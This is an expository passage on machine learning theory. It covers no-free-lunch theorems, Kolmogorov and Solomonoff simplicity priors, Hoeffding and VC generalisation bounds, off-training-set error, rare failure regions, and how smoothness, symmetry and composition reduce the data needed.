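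A weaker theorem does not require weighting the targets. It states that for every algorithm that takes only data as input, there is a target on which it does badly and another algorithm does well. In a standard textbook version, the sample covers at most half of the input space, and the algorithm's expected risk on the bad target is at least 1/4. One proof averages the risk uniformly over targets. At least half of the inputs are unseen, and the average error on those is 1/2, so the average risk is at least 1/4 and some target must have at least that risk. The average is only a step in the proof, and the theorem does not assume that targets are random. Every such algorithm therefore has an inductive bias that fails on some target.

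Sterkenburg and Grünwald then point out that many standard methods take two inputs, the data and a model chosen by the user, such as a hypothesis class. One can ask whether a method makes good use of whatever model it receives. For cross-validation the answer is yes. In a simple version that trains $m$ candidates on half of $n$ i.i.d. examples and compares them on the other half, the expected risk is at most

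$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln m}{n}}$$

above that of the best candidate. With 100 candidates and 10,000 examples, this is about 2 percentage points. By the same reasoning, anti-cross-validation ends up close to the worst candidate.

These guarantees hold for every target, but the two methods still tie on average because the best and worst candidates both have a risk close to 1/2 under the uniform average, so it makes no difference which one a method picks. For individual targets, the guarantees rule out anti-cross-validation winning by more than their small margins. The difference between off-training-set error and ordinary risk does not support Wolpert's equivalence either. With 40 yes-or-no features, uniformly distributed inputs and up to a million examples, the two differ by about one in a million on average.

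This defence of cross-validation is convincing, but it gives no reason to prefer either $f_1$ or $f_2$. Choosing the best-fitting member of $\mathcal{H}_1$ or $\mathcal{H}_2$ is justified relative to that class. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that the choice of model needs its own justification, based on further assumptions, and that the general problem of induction remains. They also admit that their division between method and model fits neural networks poorly. A large network can represent almost any function, so the class itself provides hardly any bias, and much depends on which of the functions that fit the data the training procedure finds.

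### Real data are compressible

Goldblum and colleagues take a different approach and look for a bias that suits real problems in general. Their measure of simplicity is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints a given string $x$ on a computer $U$:

$$K_U(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}$$

A program can print a million 1s with a short loop. For the results of a million coin tosses, almost certainly no program that prints them is much shorter than the list itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible lists. At most one list in 512 has a program at least ten bits shorter than the list.

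Nearly all targets in Wolpert's average are therefore incompressible, and Goldblum and colleagues prove that this alone makes them unlearnable. Take $n$ examples with random labels from $C$ classes. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier $h$ satisfies

$$\text{CE}(h) \ge \ln C - \frac{\ln 2}{n}\Big(K(h) + 2\log_2 K(h) + \log_2\tfrac{1}{\delta} + c\Big)$$

where $c$ is a constant and CE, the cross-entropy, is the average of $-\ln$ of the probability that $h$ gives to the correct label. Random guessing scores $\ln C$. The proof uses the fact that a classifier with good probabilities also provides a short code for the labels. Random labels have no short code, so a classifier can only score well on them if its own description is about as long as the list of labels, as with a lookup table.

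Real data look very different from uniformly random data. Goldblum and colleagues used a standard program to compress a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes, but after they shuffled its contents, it compressed to only 837 megabytes. The probability of compressing uniformly random data as far as the original collection is below $10^{-1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. Trained networks also compressed the labels of two image collections and of most of the tables the researchers tried. They also arranged the columns of tables about subjects such as airline delays as if they were pixels, and trained a network designed for photographs on them. The network did well even though neighbouring columns were unrelated, and a bound based on its compressed size accounted for most of its performance.

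They also tested whether language models prefer simple sequences. They generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from $(2+i) \times i$, and measured the probability that versions of GPT-3 gave to each. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for the sequence got longer, and larger versions favoured simple sequences more strongly.

GPT-3 had been trained on a great deal of structured text. To isolate the effect of training, Goldblum and colleagues generated 100,000 sequences of 100 binary symbols from each of several GPT-2 models, with and without training. They measured a sequence's complexity, in effect, as the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Coin tosses averaged 98.36, untrained models about 98.0, and trained models between 46 and 61. The gap between coin tosses and untrained models is far too large to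 be chance, but it is less than half a percent. Untrained models also produced highly repetitive short sequences much more often than coin tosses would. In the long sequences, however, most of the preference for simplicity came from training, although this measure detects only repetition.

Goldblum and colleagues reject the common view that the no-free-lunch theorems mean each problem needs its own specially designed learner. In one test, they combined a small image network with a large one and penalised reliance on the large one. The combination matched the better of the two networks on the small CIFAR-10 collection (93.9%) and on the much larger ImageNet (81.1%), but on CIFAR-100 it scored 72.0%, three points below the small network alone.

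The experiments are good evidence that the uniform distribution misdescribes the data people actually collect. Whether a preference for simplicity explains the success of neural networks is a separate question. Ebtekar and colleagues identify a gap in the argument as an answer to the no-free-lunch theorems. The argument relies on inferring from past datasets that future ones will be compressible too, and the result about series of problems applies to that inference. Wolpert similarly objects that attempts to refute the theorems with algorithmic information theory simply assume a particular distribution over targets. Goldblum and colleagues themselves say they cannot be sure their observations hold for all datasets.

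### Solomonoff induction

Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method of prediction in 1964 that uses every possible program. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) describes the question behind it, which is how likely a universal computer, one that can run any program, is to produce a given output if its program is random. A particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so outputs with short programs are much more likely than others. Solomonoff induction uses these probabilities to predict the next bit of a sequence from the bits so far.

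One can also describe the method as a weighted mixture of predictors $\nu_i$, with larger weights $w_i$ for shorter programs. The mixture gives a sequence $x$ the probability $\xi(x) = \sum_i w_i\nu_i(x)$. To score a predictor, take its log loss $L(\nu, x) = \log_2 \frac{1}{\nu(x)}$, which is large if the predictor gave low probabilities to the bits that occurred. Since $\xi(x)$ is at least $w_i\nu_i(x)$,

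$$L(\xi, x) - L(\nu_i, x) \le \log_2\frac{1}{w_i}$$

The regret is the mixture's total loss minus a given predictor's. If that predictor has weight $2^{-100}$, the regret is at most 100 bits, whatever the sequence's length or source.

The bound is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems. If the bits are coin tosses, no predictor can average less than one bit of loss per toss under this loss function. The mixture favours short programs, and it does only a constant number of bits worse in total because a very short program can predict "fifty-fifty" every time. If there is a pattern, the mixture can save an unlimited number of bits.

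The method is an ideal that no computer can run. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, explains why with an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 1/2. The predictor never learns this sequence, yet the sequence is computable, so some other program predicts it perfectly. A predictor that eventually learns every computable pattern therefore cannot be computable.

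### Simple in which language?

A more basic objection is that program length depends on the programming language. By a theorem of Kolmogorov's, which *On the impossibility of discovering a formula for primes using AI* (2023) gives in full, the complexities of a string on two universal computers differ by less than a constant:

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| < c(U, V)$$

The constant is roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. It does not depend on $x$, but it can be arbitrarily large. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) contrasts a "natural" computer, on which a string of zeros is simpler than zeros followed by ones, with a "gruesome" one, on which the opposite is true. After the same run of zeros, predictions based on the two computers can differ on which bit is more likely to come next.

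Enough data will bring the two into agreement in the limit, but that is little help with three observations. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge that, for sequences of any fixed length, a suitable choice of computer can produce practically any preferences. For instance, one could design a language in which the shortest program for the 19-point problem computes $f_2$.

Ebtekar and colleagues give up on absolute simplicity and ask what is accessible to a learner given the information it already has. For example, the words "text of Hamlet" specify the whole play to someone who owns a copy. They represent everything the learner has, including data, software and programming languages, by a string $q$ that every program can read. Their predictor $M^q$ is Solomonoff induction with access to $q$. If the learner has a better language than the reference computer's, then $q$ contains an interpreter for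 it, and a program only needs to specify where the interpreter is.

Let $\mu_p$ be a rival predictor with program $p$. Their main theorem bounds the regret against it on any data $x$:

$$L(M^q, x) - L(\mu_p, x) \le MI^q(p : x) + c, \qquad MI^q(p : x) = \log_2\frac{M^{p \oplus q}(x)}{M^q(x)}$$

Here $M^{p \oplus q}$ has access to both $p$ and $q$, and $c$ depends only on the reference computer. The quantity $MI^q(p : x)$ measures how much the rival's program would help predict the data, beyond what $q$ already provides. A rival can therefore predict much better than the learner only if its program contains information about the data that the learner lacked, such as next year's sports results. A second theorem shows that no short program, even one that uses random numbers, can be expected to generate such information from $q$. If people and their machines can carry out only computable procedures,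 nobody with the same information as the learner can design a predictor that is likely to do much better.

In the 19-point example, this distinguishes $f_1$ from $f_2$, which class size did not. We can easily write a program that selects $f_1$ after the first observation, $f(4) = 4$. A program that selects $f_2$ that early would need to contain information equivalent to the other two observations.

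The theorem improves on an appeal to simplicity because it compares $M^q$ with methods someone could actually use. It assumes nothing about how the world produces data, so it guarantees only that no realistic alternative will predict much better than $M^q$, not that $M^q$ will predict well. The constant $c$ matters in small problems. The complete table for the 19 numbers holds about 81 bits, so a constant of that size would make the bound uninformative, although Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a good choice of reference computer keeps $c$ small.

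The result also fails for the right-or-wrong loss in Wolpert's theorem. Putnam's construction gives a sequence on which the bit with the higher probability under $M^q$ is wrong every time, while either the rule "always 0" or the rule "always 1" is right at least half the time. Ebtekar and colleagues doubt that such a sequence would arise naturally, but they have no proof that covers this loss.

The theorem also does not single out one correct $q$. A learner whose background information made $f_2$ easy to specify could predict 9 where we predict 0. The same guarantee would hold for both predictions, each relative to the background information behind it.

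## What a random sample can guarantee

The counting argument behind the no-free-lunch theorems does not depend on how the sample was collected. If the inputs are drawn at random from the same distribution as future inputs, a function's error rate on the sample is an estimate of its risk, much as a poll of 1,000 voters gives an estimate for a whole country. This requires no assumption about the target function, but the function being evaluated must be fixed before anyone looks at the sample. A learning algorithm breaks that condition because it chooses its function to fit the sample.

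### Testing one fixed function

Take a trained classifier $h$ and $n$ fresh i.i.d. examples from the training distribution $P$. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the error on these examples differs from the risk by $\varepsilon$ or more:

$$\Pr\big[|R_P(h) - \hat{R}_S(h)| \ge \varepsilon\big] \le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side equal to $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the margin that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

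$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

With 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence, the margin is 0.014, so a classifier that gets 1% of the examples wrong has a risk of at most about 2.4%. The size of the input space does not appear in the formula, so the margin is the same for a million possible inputs as for the $10^{236}$ black-and-white images. Halving the margin takes four times as many examples.

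Gorriz (2026), in *When Is Accuracy Evidence?*, derives the inequality from exponential averages. Let $\Delta$ be the risk minus the test error. A positive quantity rarely exceeds its own average by a large factor (Markov's inequality), so for any $\lambda > 0$,

$$\Pr[\Delta \ge \varepsilon] \le e^{-\lambda\varepsilon}\,\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda\Delta}] \le e^{\lambda^2/8n \,-\, \lambda\varepsilon}$$

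The second step uses independence, which turns the average into a product of $n$ factors, one per example. Each factor is at most $e^{\lambda^2/8n^2}$ because every loss lies between 0 and 1. The resulting bound is smallest at $\lambda = 4n\varepsilon$, where it equals $e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. Allowing for errors in both directions doubles this bound.

The margin has to be wide enough for an error rate of 50%, where chance variation is greatest. Gorriz also gives a version that takes the variance into account. At a true error rate of 1%, this version limits how far the true rate can exceed the test error to about 0.25 percentage points, compared with 1.2 for the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality.

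Dependence between examples can make the real margin much wider. Suppose the 10,000 digits came from 100 writers, and the classifier got each writer's digits either all right or all wrong. The test would then amount to only 100 independent examples, with a margin of 0.14. In some fields the examples are not randomly selected. *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) mentions drug discovery, where chemists test only the compounds they have picked as promising.

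The 95% also describes the procedure, not the particular result. At least 95% of possible test sets give an estimate within the margin, but nobody can tell whether theirs is one of them. Sterkenburg (2024) warns in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* that this makes such guarantees easy to misread.

### Choosing from many functions

If 1,000 people each predict ten coin tosses, each person has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one of them does is 62%. Treating the winner's perfect score as evidence of skill would be a mistake, and a learning algorithm that picks the function with the lowest training error risks the same mistake.

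Each function has a small set of unrepresentative samples, on which its error is far from its risk. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out that Hoeffding's inequality limits the size of each set but not how much the sets for different functions overlap. If they hardly overlap, together they may cover nearly all samples, so that almost every sample is misleading about some function. The algorithm may then choose exactly that function, as happens with the lookup table.

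The union bound deals with the worst case by adding up the probabilities. For a class of $m$ functions, chosen before anyone sees the data,

$$\Pr\Big[\max_{h \in \mathcal{H}}|R_P(h) - \hat{R}_S(h)| \ge \varepsilon\Big] \le 2m\,e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln m + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The margin now holds for all $m$ functions at once, so it holds for whichever one the algorithm picks. It depends on $m$ only through the logarithm of $m$, so it grows slowly as functions are added. With 10,000 training examples and $2^{100}$ functions (about $10^{30}$), the margin is 0.06.

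Inputs made of 20 yes-or-no features can take $2^{20}$, or about a million, different values, so the class of all functions that label them yes or no has $2^{1{,}048{,}576}$ members. For this class, the margin with 10,000 examples is 6.0, which is useless because two error rates can never differ by more than 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take 36 million examples, about 35 times the number of possible inputs.

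By the same formula, if researchers fix 1,000 classifiers in advance and score them all on the same 10,000 test examples, the margin grows only from 0.014 to 0.023. In practice, they look at the scores before designing the next classifier, so the classifiers are not fixed in advance and this calculation does not apply. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes this practice as common and gives the ImageNet competition as an example.

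### Shattering and VC dimension

The union bound fails for infinite classes, and *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) describes it as likely to be very poor for large finite ones. But many infinite classes behave like small ones on a finite sample. For example, there are infinitely many functions on a line that output "no" up to some threshold and "yes" beyond it, but on $n$ points they produce only $n+1$ different labellings, because the labelling depends only on how many points fall on the "no" side.

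To count labellings instead of functions, the theory first has to remove the risk, which depends on every possible input. Vapnik and Chervonenkis did this with an imaginary second sample of $n$ examples, known as the ghost sample. If a function's training error is far from its risk, it will probably also be far from its error on the ghost sample. Both errors depend only on how the function labels the $2n$ points. von Luxburg and Schölkopf give the resulting bound as

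$$\Pr\Big[\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}}|R_P(h) - \hat{R}_S(h)| > \varepsilon\Big] \le 2\,\mathcal{N}(\mathcal{H}, 2n)\,e^{-n\varepsilon^2/4}$$

where $\mathcal{N}(\mathcal{H}, 2n)$ is the largest number of labellings that the class can produce on $2n$ points. For thresholds and 10,000 examples, that number is 20,001 and the margin is 0.07.

A class shatters a set of points if it can produce every labelling of them. The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because they can't label the left of two points "yes" and the right one "no". Straight lines that divide a plane into two sides shatter any three points that are not in a row, but no set of four. For example, no line separates one diagonal pair of a square's corners from the other. The VC dimension is therefore 3, and with $p$ input coordinates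 instead of two it is $p+1$.

If a class of functions has finite VC dimension $d$, it can produce at most $(en/d)^d$ labellings of $n \ge d$ points. This bound grows like a power of $n$, while the total number of possible labellings, $2^n$, grows exponentially. For example, functions that decide whether an image shows a zero from a weighted sum of its 784 pixels have VC dimension 785. On 120,000 points, they produce at most about $10^{2{,}056}$ of the roughly $10^{36{,}124}$ possible labellings.

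The margin for 60,000 training examples is still 0.56, which is hardly useful. The plain union bound is tighter here. If a computer stores each of the 785 numbers in 32 bits, there are $2^{25{,}120}$ functions and the margin is 0.38. VC dimension gives a bound that doesn't depend on the number of bits, and an exact criterion for which infinite classes are learnable.

VC dimension can be infinite even when a class of functions has only one adjustable number. Sterkenburg gives the standard example of sine curves, $\sin(\alpha x)$, where the sign of the curve is the label. Only $\alpha$ can be adjusted, but on suitably placed points a fast enough oscillation can produce any labelling.

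The fundamental theorem of statistical learning states that for classification with two labels, four properties of a hypothesis class are equivalent:

- The VC dimension is finite.
- The class has uniform convergence, meaning that with enough examples, all its functions probably have training errors close to their risks, whatever the distribution.
- Some algorithm learns the class, which means that for every distribution it probably returns a function with nearly the lowest risk in the class, given a sample size that does not depend on the distribution.
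- Choosing the function with the lowest training error is such an algorithm.

The step from uniform convergence to learning is short. If all training errors are within $\varepsilon$ of the risks, then the chosen function's risk is at most its training error plus $\varepsilon$. Its training error is no higher than that of the best function in the class, which is at most that function's risk plus $\varepsilon$. The chosen function is thus within $2\varepsilon$ of the best. The theorem also has a quantitative form, in which the necessary number of examples is proportional to

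$$\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

up to constant factors, both as a sufficient number and as a minimum for a guarantee that covers all distributions.

For large neural networks these guarantees are empty, as Sterkenburg and colleagues note. The digit network has 556,510 weights and biases, stored in 32 bits each, which gives a union-bound margin of about 10, but an error rate cannot exceed 1. Measures that use the data do not always help. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class can fit coin-toss labels on the actual inputs, and von Luxburg and Schölkopf write that it usually gives much sharper bounds. However, a network that can fit such labels perfectly has the highest possible Rademacher complexity.

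### Estimation error and approximation error

Finding nearly the best function in a class is of little use if the best one is bad. The risk of the chosen function $\hat{h}$ has two parts:

$$R_P(\hat{h}) = \underbrace{\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_P(h)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R_P(\hat{h}) - \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_P(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

Uniform convergence controls only the estimation error. In the problem with the numbers from 0 to 18, the straight lines and the rival class $\mathcal{H}_2$ have 361 functions each, so the union bound gives both the same margin. If the target is $f_1(x) = x$ and all inputs are equally likely, the approximation error is zero for the straight lines but 16/19, or about 84%, for $\mathcal{H}_2$, because its functions agree with $f_1$ on at most three of the 19 inputs.

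Sterkenburg argues that this still gives a reason to prefer simple classes, meaning classes with low capacity. Anyone who wants a guarantee has to express their assumptions as a small class, and the smaller the class, the stronger the guarantee. This is not a reason to prefer simple functions, because an equally small class of very complicated functions has the same estimation guarantee, provided somebody chose it before seeing the data.

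Structural risk minimisation is a way to choose the class and the function together. The user arranges several classes in order of capacity, $\mathcal{H}_1, \dots, \mathcal{H}_k$, and the method minimises the training error plus a penalty:

$$\hat{h} = \arg\min_{h}\;\Big[\hat{R}_S(h) + \varepsilon_{i(h)}(n, \delta/k)\Big]$$

Here $i(h)$ is the first class that contains $h$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the margin for that class. Dividing $\delta$ by $k$ accounts for another union bound, over the classes. The table shows a made-up example with four classes, 10,000 training examples and 95% confidence.

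| Functions in the class | Lowest training error | Penalty | Bound on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2^{10}$ | 0.300 | 0.025 | 0.325 |
| $2^{100}$ | 0.120 | 0.061 | 0.181 |
| $2^{1{,}000}$ | 0.050 | 0.187 | 0.237 |
| $2^{10{,}000}$ | 0.000 | 0.589 | 0.589 |

The method picks the function from the second class, although the fourth class contains one that fits the data exactly. Many practical methods similarly add a penalty for complicated functions to the training loss, and in some bounds each function has its own penalty, based on a prior probability.

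If the classes grow slowly enough with the sample and can eventually approximate any function, the risk converges to the lowest that any classifier could achieve. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf stress that nobody can say how fast it converges. For any fixed sequence of classes, some distributions make the approximation error fall arbitrarily slowly.

### How this fits with no free lunch

Suppose a fixed two-label classifier correctly classifies all 10,000 random test images. By Hoeffding's inequality, its risk is below 1.4% with 95% confidence. Yet among all the target functions that agree with those 10,000 labels, half disagree with the classifier on any given unseen image, and for nearly all of them, its error rate across all unseen images is close to 50%.

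Hoeffding's inequality and the count don't contradict each other, because the inequality is about a fixed target and all the samples that could have been drawn, while the count is about a fixed sample and all targets. If the classifier is wrong half the time on a target, the probability of 10,000 right answers in a row is about $10^{-3{,}010}$. Someone who started out treating every target as equally likely would still have to conclude that this coincidence had happened, because targets close to the classifier make up an even smaller share of all targets.

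Wolpert's theorem also concerns the off-training-set error instead of the risk. *Some observations concerning Off Training Set (OTS) error* (2019) argues that one version of the theorem applies only if training and test data come from distributions with no overlap, as with a network trained on handwriting and tested on faces. That is too dismissive of the general result, which also holds when both come from a single distribution and the score leaves out test inputs that appeared in training.

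Roos and colleagues showed that the choice of error often makes little difference. Let $C$ be the sample coverage, the probability that a new input already appears in the sample. The risk is then a weighted average of the error on seen inputs and the error on unseen ones:

$$R = C\,R^{\text{seen}} + (1-C)\,R^{\text{off}}$$

Subtracting this from $R^{\text{off}}$ gives

$$R^{\text{off}} - R = C\,(R^{\text{off}} - R^{\text{seen}}), \qquad \text{so} \qquad |R^{\text{off}} - R| \le C$$

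because the two error rates in the bracket differ by at most 1. Dropping the first term of the weighted average gives a second inequality, $R^{\text{off}} \le R/(1-C)$, which is stronger when the risk is small.

Repeated inputs in the sample provide evidence about its unknown coverage. If a few inputs had most of the probability, a large sample would almost certainly contain many repetitions, so a large sample with few repetitions probably has low coverage. Roos and colleagues used this reasoning to derive an upper bound on $C$ that holds with 95% confidence for any distribution.

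| Dataset | Examples | Repetitions | Bound on the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 4,177 | 0 | 0.038 |
| Adult | 32,562 | 25 | 0.096 |
| Letter Recognition | 20,000 | 1,332 | 0.65 |

If a classifier for the Adult records has a risk of 15%, its error on unseen records is at most 24.6% by the first inequality and 16.6% by the second. The value for Letter Recognition is large mostly because the method is conservative, since the Good-Turing estimate of the coverage there is only 7% to 13%. The coverage does not depend on the classifier, so the bound holds for every function in the class at once, however large the class is.

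Random sampling supports a conclusion about a fixed function's error on unseen inputs, with no assumption about the target. Roos and colleagues' result, together with Hoeffding's inequality, establishes this. It refutes the claim they were answering, that without prior assumptions the error on a sample is "meaningless" as a guide to unseen cases. But random sampling can't ensure that a learner will find a function with a low error.

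### A bound that ignores the model

Suzuki and Wang (2025), in *Overfitting has a limitation*, prove a bound on the generalisation gap that holds for hypothesis classes of any size. It depends on how concentrated the data distribution is, which they measure by the Rényi entropy. For a distribution $Q$ over input-output pairs $z$ and a number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

$$H_\alpha(Q) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\ln\sum_z Q(z)^\alpha$$

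The exponential of this entropy is an effective number of different examples. If $k$ examples are equally likely, it equals $k$, and if a few of them have most of the probability, it can be much smaller. The bound on the gap is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{\kappa \ln n}{n}}, \qquad \kappa = \min_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} n^\alpha\, e^{(1-\alpha)H_\alpha(Q)}$$

The theorem requires a countable set of possible examples, which is always the case on a computer, and a deterministic algorithm that ignores the order of the data. The output of such an algorithm depends only on how often each example occurs. If the data are concentrated, only a limited number of combinations of counts are likely, so only a limited number of outputs are likely. The proof applies a weighted union bound to those outputs instead of the whole class.

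The bound also gives one possible explanation for why networks generalise badly after training on random labels. Giving each input a random label from ten classes multiplies the effective number of examples by ten, and the amount of data that suffices grows by at least the same factor. A matching no-free-lunch theorem shows that this dependence on the effective number is unavoidable in the worst case. For any learner trained on at most $n_0$ examples, there is a distribution whose effective number of examples is at most $2n_0$ and on which the learner's expected risk is at least 1/4.

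Suzuki and Wang conclude that their result supports the use of ever larger models on real data, which are far from uniform. That conclusion is too strong for images or long texts. The theorem covers every deterministic, order-independent algorithm, including the lookup table for the digits. That table's generalisation gap is about 0.9, so no valid bound that covers all these algorithms can be smaller for handwritten digits. Even with 1,000 equally likely examples and a million draws, the full formula bounds the gap at 0.25 with 95% confidence. Suzuki and Wang also say that nobody can estimate the entropy well enough in practice to explain existing models, and that the theorem does not yet cover stochastic gradient descent.

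### Rare regions

All these guarantees concern an average over the training distribution. Suppose some kind of input has a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the classifier gets every such input wrong. The chance that a test set of 10,000 examples contains none of them is

$$(1 - 10^{-5})^{10{,}000} \approx 0.905$$

About 90% of the time, then, the test set contains none of the inputs that cause the failure. The failure adds only 0.00001 to the risk, less than a thousandth of Hoeffding's margin. A system that handles ten million inputs a day would still make about 100 such errors daily, and more if these inputs were more common in deployment. The test set would need about 300,000 examples to have a 95% chance of including even one such input.

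A thousand such regions would together have a probability of 1% and would produce about 100 errors in the test. Most of the regions, however, would still contribute no example, so the test could be used to estimate their combined effect but not to locate most of them.

The same difficulty arises in training. Gorriz discusses brain-imaging studies in which one diagnosis covers several subtypes of patient. Cross-validation trains on only part of an already small sample, and that part may contain few or no patients of a rare subtype.

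There is also no dependable way to measure the probability a sample has missed (the missing mass) when it is small. The Good-Turing estimate has a small absolute error, but even an error of 0.001 is too large to distinguish a missing mass of 1 in 10,000 from one of 1 in a million. *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* (2015) proves that no estimator can guarantee a small relative error for every distribution.

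Testers who suspect that a learned function makes many errors in a particular region of inputs can sample from that region directly. With ten thousand random examples from it, they can estimate the error rate there to within 0.014, no matter how rare such inputs are in ordinary use.

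## How smoothness and structure reduce the data needed

Random sampling lets us measure how well a function does on unseen inputs, but a learner still has to find a good function. For that, the outputs in the sample must carry some information about the missing ones. The simplest assumption that makes this possible is that the target function changes gradually. A function $f$ is Lipschitz with constant $K$ if, for any two inputs,

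$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le K\,\|x - x'\|$$

where $\|x - x'\|$ is the distance between them. If $K = 1$ and a training example shows that $f(x') = 3$, then $f$ lies between 2.9 and 3.1 at every input within 0.1 of $x'$. The assumption rules out all other values there, so the possible outputs no longer split evenly. How much data a learner needs then depends on how close a typical new input is to the training inputs, and therefore on the dimension.

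### Averaging over neighbours

Suppose each training output is $y_i = f(x_i) + \epsilon_i$, where the errors $\epsilon_i$ are independent, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$. Nearest-neighbour averaging predicts the output at $x$ as the mean output of the $k$ training inputs closest to $x$.

Two things make this prediction inexact. The noise does not cancel completely, and the mean of $k$ independent errors has a variance of $\sigma^2/k$. The neighbours also sit at slightly different inputs, where $f$ has slightly different values, and this causes a bias. If $n$ inputs lie evenly spread over a $d$-dimensional cube with sides of length 1, a neighbourhood that contains $k$ of them is about $(k/n)^{1/d}$ wide, so the bias is at most about $K(k/n)^{1/d}$. The expected squared error is then at most about

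$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k} + K^2\Big(\frac{k}{n}\Big)^{2/d}$$

Using more neighbours lowers the first term and raises the second. With $K = \sigma = 1$, the two terms are equal at $k = n^{2/(2+d)}$, where the error is of order $n^{-2/(2+d)}$.

In 1982 the statistician Charles Stone settled how fast the error can fall for smoother functions. The smoothness $b$ is roughly the number of derivatives that stay bounded. The Lipschitz condition corresponds to $b = 1$, and for $b = 2$ the slope of the function must be Lipschitz too. The minimax rate is the best rate that any method can guarantee for every function in such a class, and it is

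$$n^{-2b/(2b+d)}$$

For $b = 1$, nearest-neighbour averaging achieves it. Ignoring constants, a squared error of 0.01 then requires the following numbers of examples:

| Dimension | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | $10^3$ |
| 10 | $10^{12}$ |
| 100 | $10^{102}$ |

Reducing the noise to 0.01 takes 100 neighbours, and reducing the squared bias to 0.01 requires them all to lie within about 0.1 of the new input. A cube with sides of 0.1 takes up $10^{-d}$ of the volume, so the whole space needs $100 \times 10^d$ examples. With exact outputs, one neighbour would be enough, which removes the factor of 100, but 100 dimensions would still require $10^{100}$ examples.

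A smoother target needs less data, because a method can fit a slope or a curve to the neighbouring examples instead of a constant. In 100 dimensions, the requirement falls to $10^{52}$ examples for smoothness $b = 2$, $10^{12}$ for $b = 10$ and $10^4$ for $b = 50$. The requirement stays manageable only if the smoothness grows in proportion to the dimension, which Favero (2025), in *The Physics of Data and Tasks*, calls implausible in practice. These figures leave out constants, which can also grow quickly with the dimension.

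### Intrinsic dimension and symmetry

If the inputs lie on a surface of low intrinsic dimension, that dimension replaces $d$ in the rate. Nearest-neighbour averaging benefits without adjustment because it uses only distances between points. For Lipschitz targets on a ten-dimensional surface in the space of 784-pixel digit images, the table's figure of $10^{12}$ samples applies instead of $10^{786}$.

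The inputs can lie slightly off the surface. Nagler and Langer (2026), in *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions*, measure dimension by counting the boxes of side $\varepsilon$ needed to cover the inputs. If the count grows like $\varepsilon^{-d}$ as the boxes shrink, the dimension is $d$. This definition also works for irregular sets such as fractals. If inputs stray from the surface by up to $\delta$, the count stays low as long as the boxes are wider than about $3\delta$, so small errors in the pixels do little harm.

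For photographs, however, this explanation seems insufficient because even the intrinsic dimension is too high. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, cite an estimate of about 50 for the intrinsic dimension of ImageNet, which has about $10^7$ images. At the Lipschitz rate, learning would require $10^{52}$ images. Favero adds that kernel methods, which predict from a fixed measure of similarity to the training inputs, can exploit both smoothness and low intrinsic dimension. Deep networks often do much better than kernel methods on real data, so they must also be using some other structure.

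Symmetry is one kind of structure that can reduce the data needed. A 7 is still a 7 if it moves two pixels to the left, so one labelled image also provides the label for its shifted copies. Convolutional networks build this in by applying the same small filters at every position in the image. A 3 by 3 filter has nine weights, which it uses to compute a weighted sum of the pixels under it. A fully connected layer that turned 784 pixels into 784 new values would need 614,656 weights.

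Favero reviews a proof that building in a symmetry can reduce the data needed by a factor equal to the number of transformations. A 28 by 28 image has 784 shifts, if pixels that leave on one side come back on the other. Dividing $10^{102}$ by 784 makes little difference, but some symmetries include far more transformations. For example, 20 inputs whose order does not matter have $20!$ orderings, about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$. Similarly, if 16 parts of an image can each move independently to nine nearby positions without changing the label, there are $9^{16}$ combinations, about $2 \times 10^{15}$. This may partly explain why image recognition is feasible, since stretching or bending an object slightly rarely changes what it is.

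A convolutional filter also looks at only a small patch of the image, and this matters more for the rate than sharing weights between positions. Favero analysed very wide networks with one convolutional layer in a simplified "lazy" regime, where the weights barely move from their random starting values. If the target is a sum of functions of small patches, the exponent of the learning curve depends on the size of the filter, not the image, and sharing weights does not change the exponent. However, such a sum can't represent targets in which the meaning of one patch depends on what is in another.

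### Functions made of simpler functions

Composition allows distant parts to interact. Take a function of four variables with the form

$$f(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4) = g\big(h_1(x_1, x_2),\, h_2(x_3, x_4)\big)$$

The output depends on all four inputs, but each of the three functions takes only two. Seven levels of two-input functions can combine a hundred inputs in the same way.

Schmidt-Hieber (2017), in *Nonparametric Regression Using Deep Neural Networks with ReLU Activation Function*, worked out the rate for targets of this kind. Suppose that the target applies steps $0, 1, \dots, q$ in turn, and that each function in step $i$ has smoothness $b_i$ and depends on at most $t_i$ variables. Up to logarithmic factors, the expected squared error is

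$$\max_{i}\; n^{-2b_i^*/(2b_i^* + t_i)}, \qquad b_i^* = b_i \prod_{j>i}\min(b_j, 1)$$

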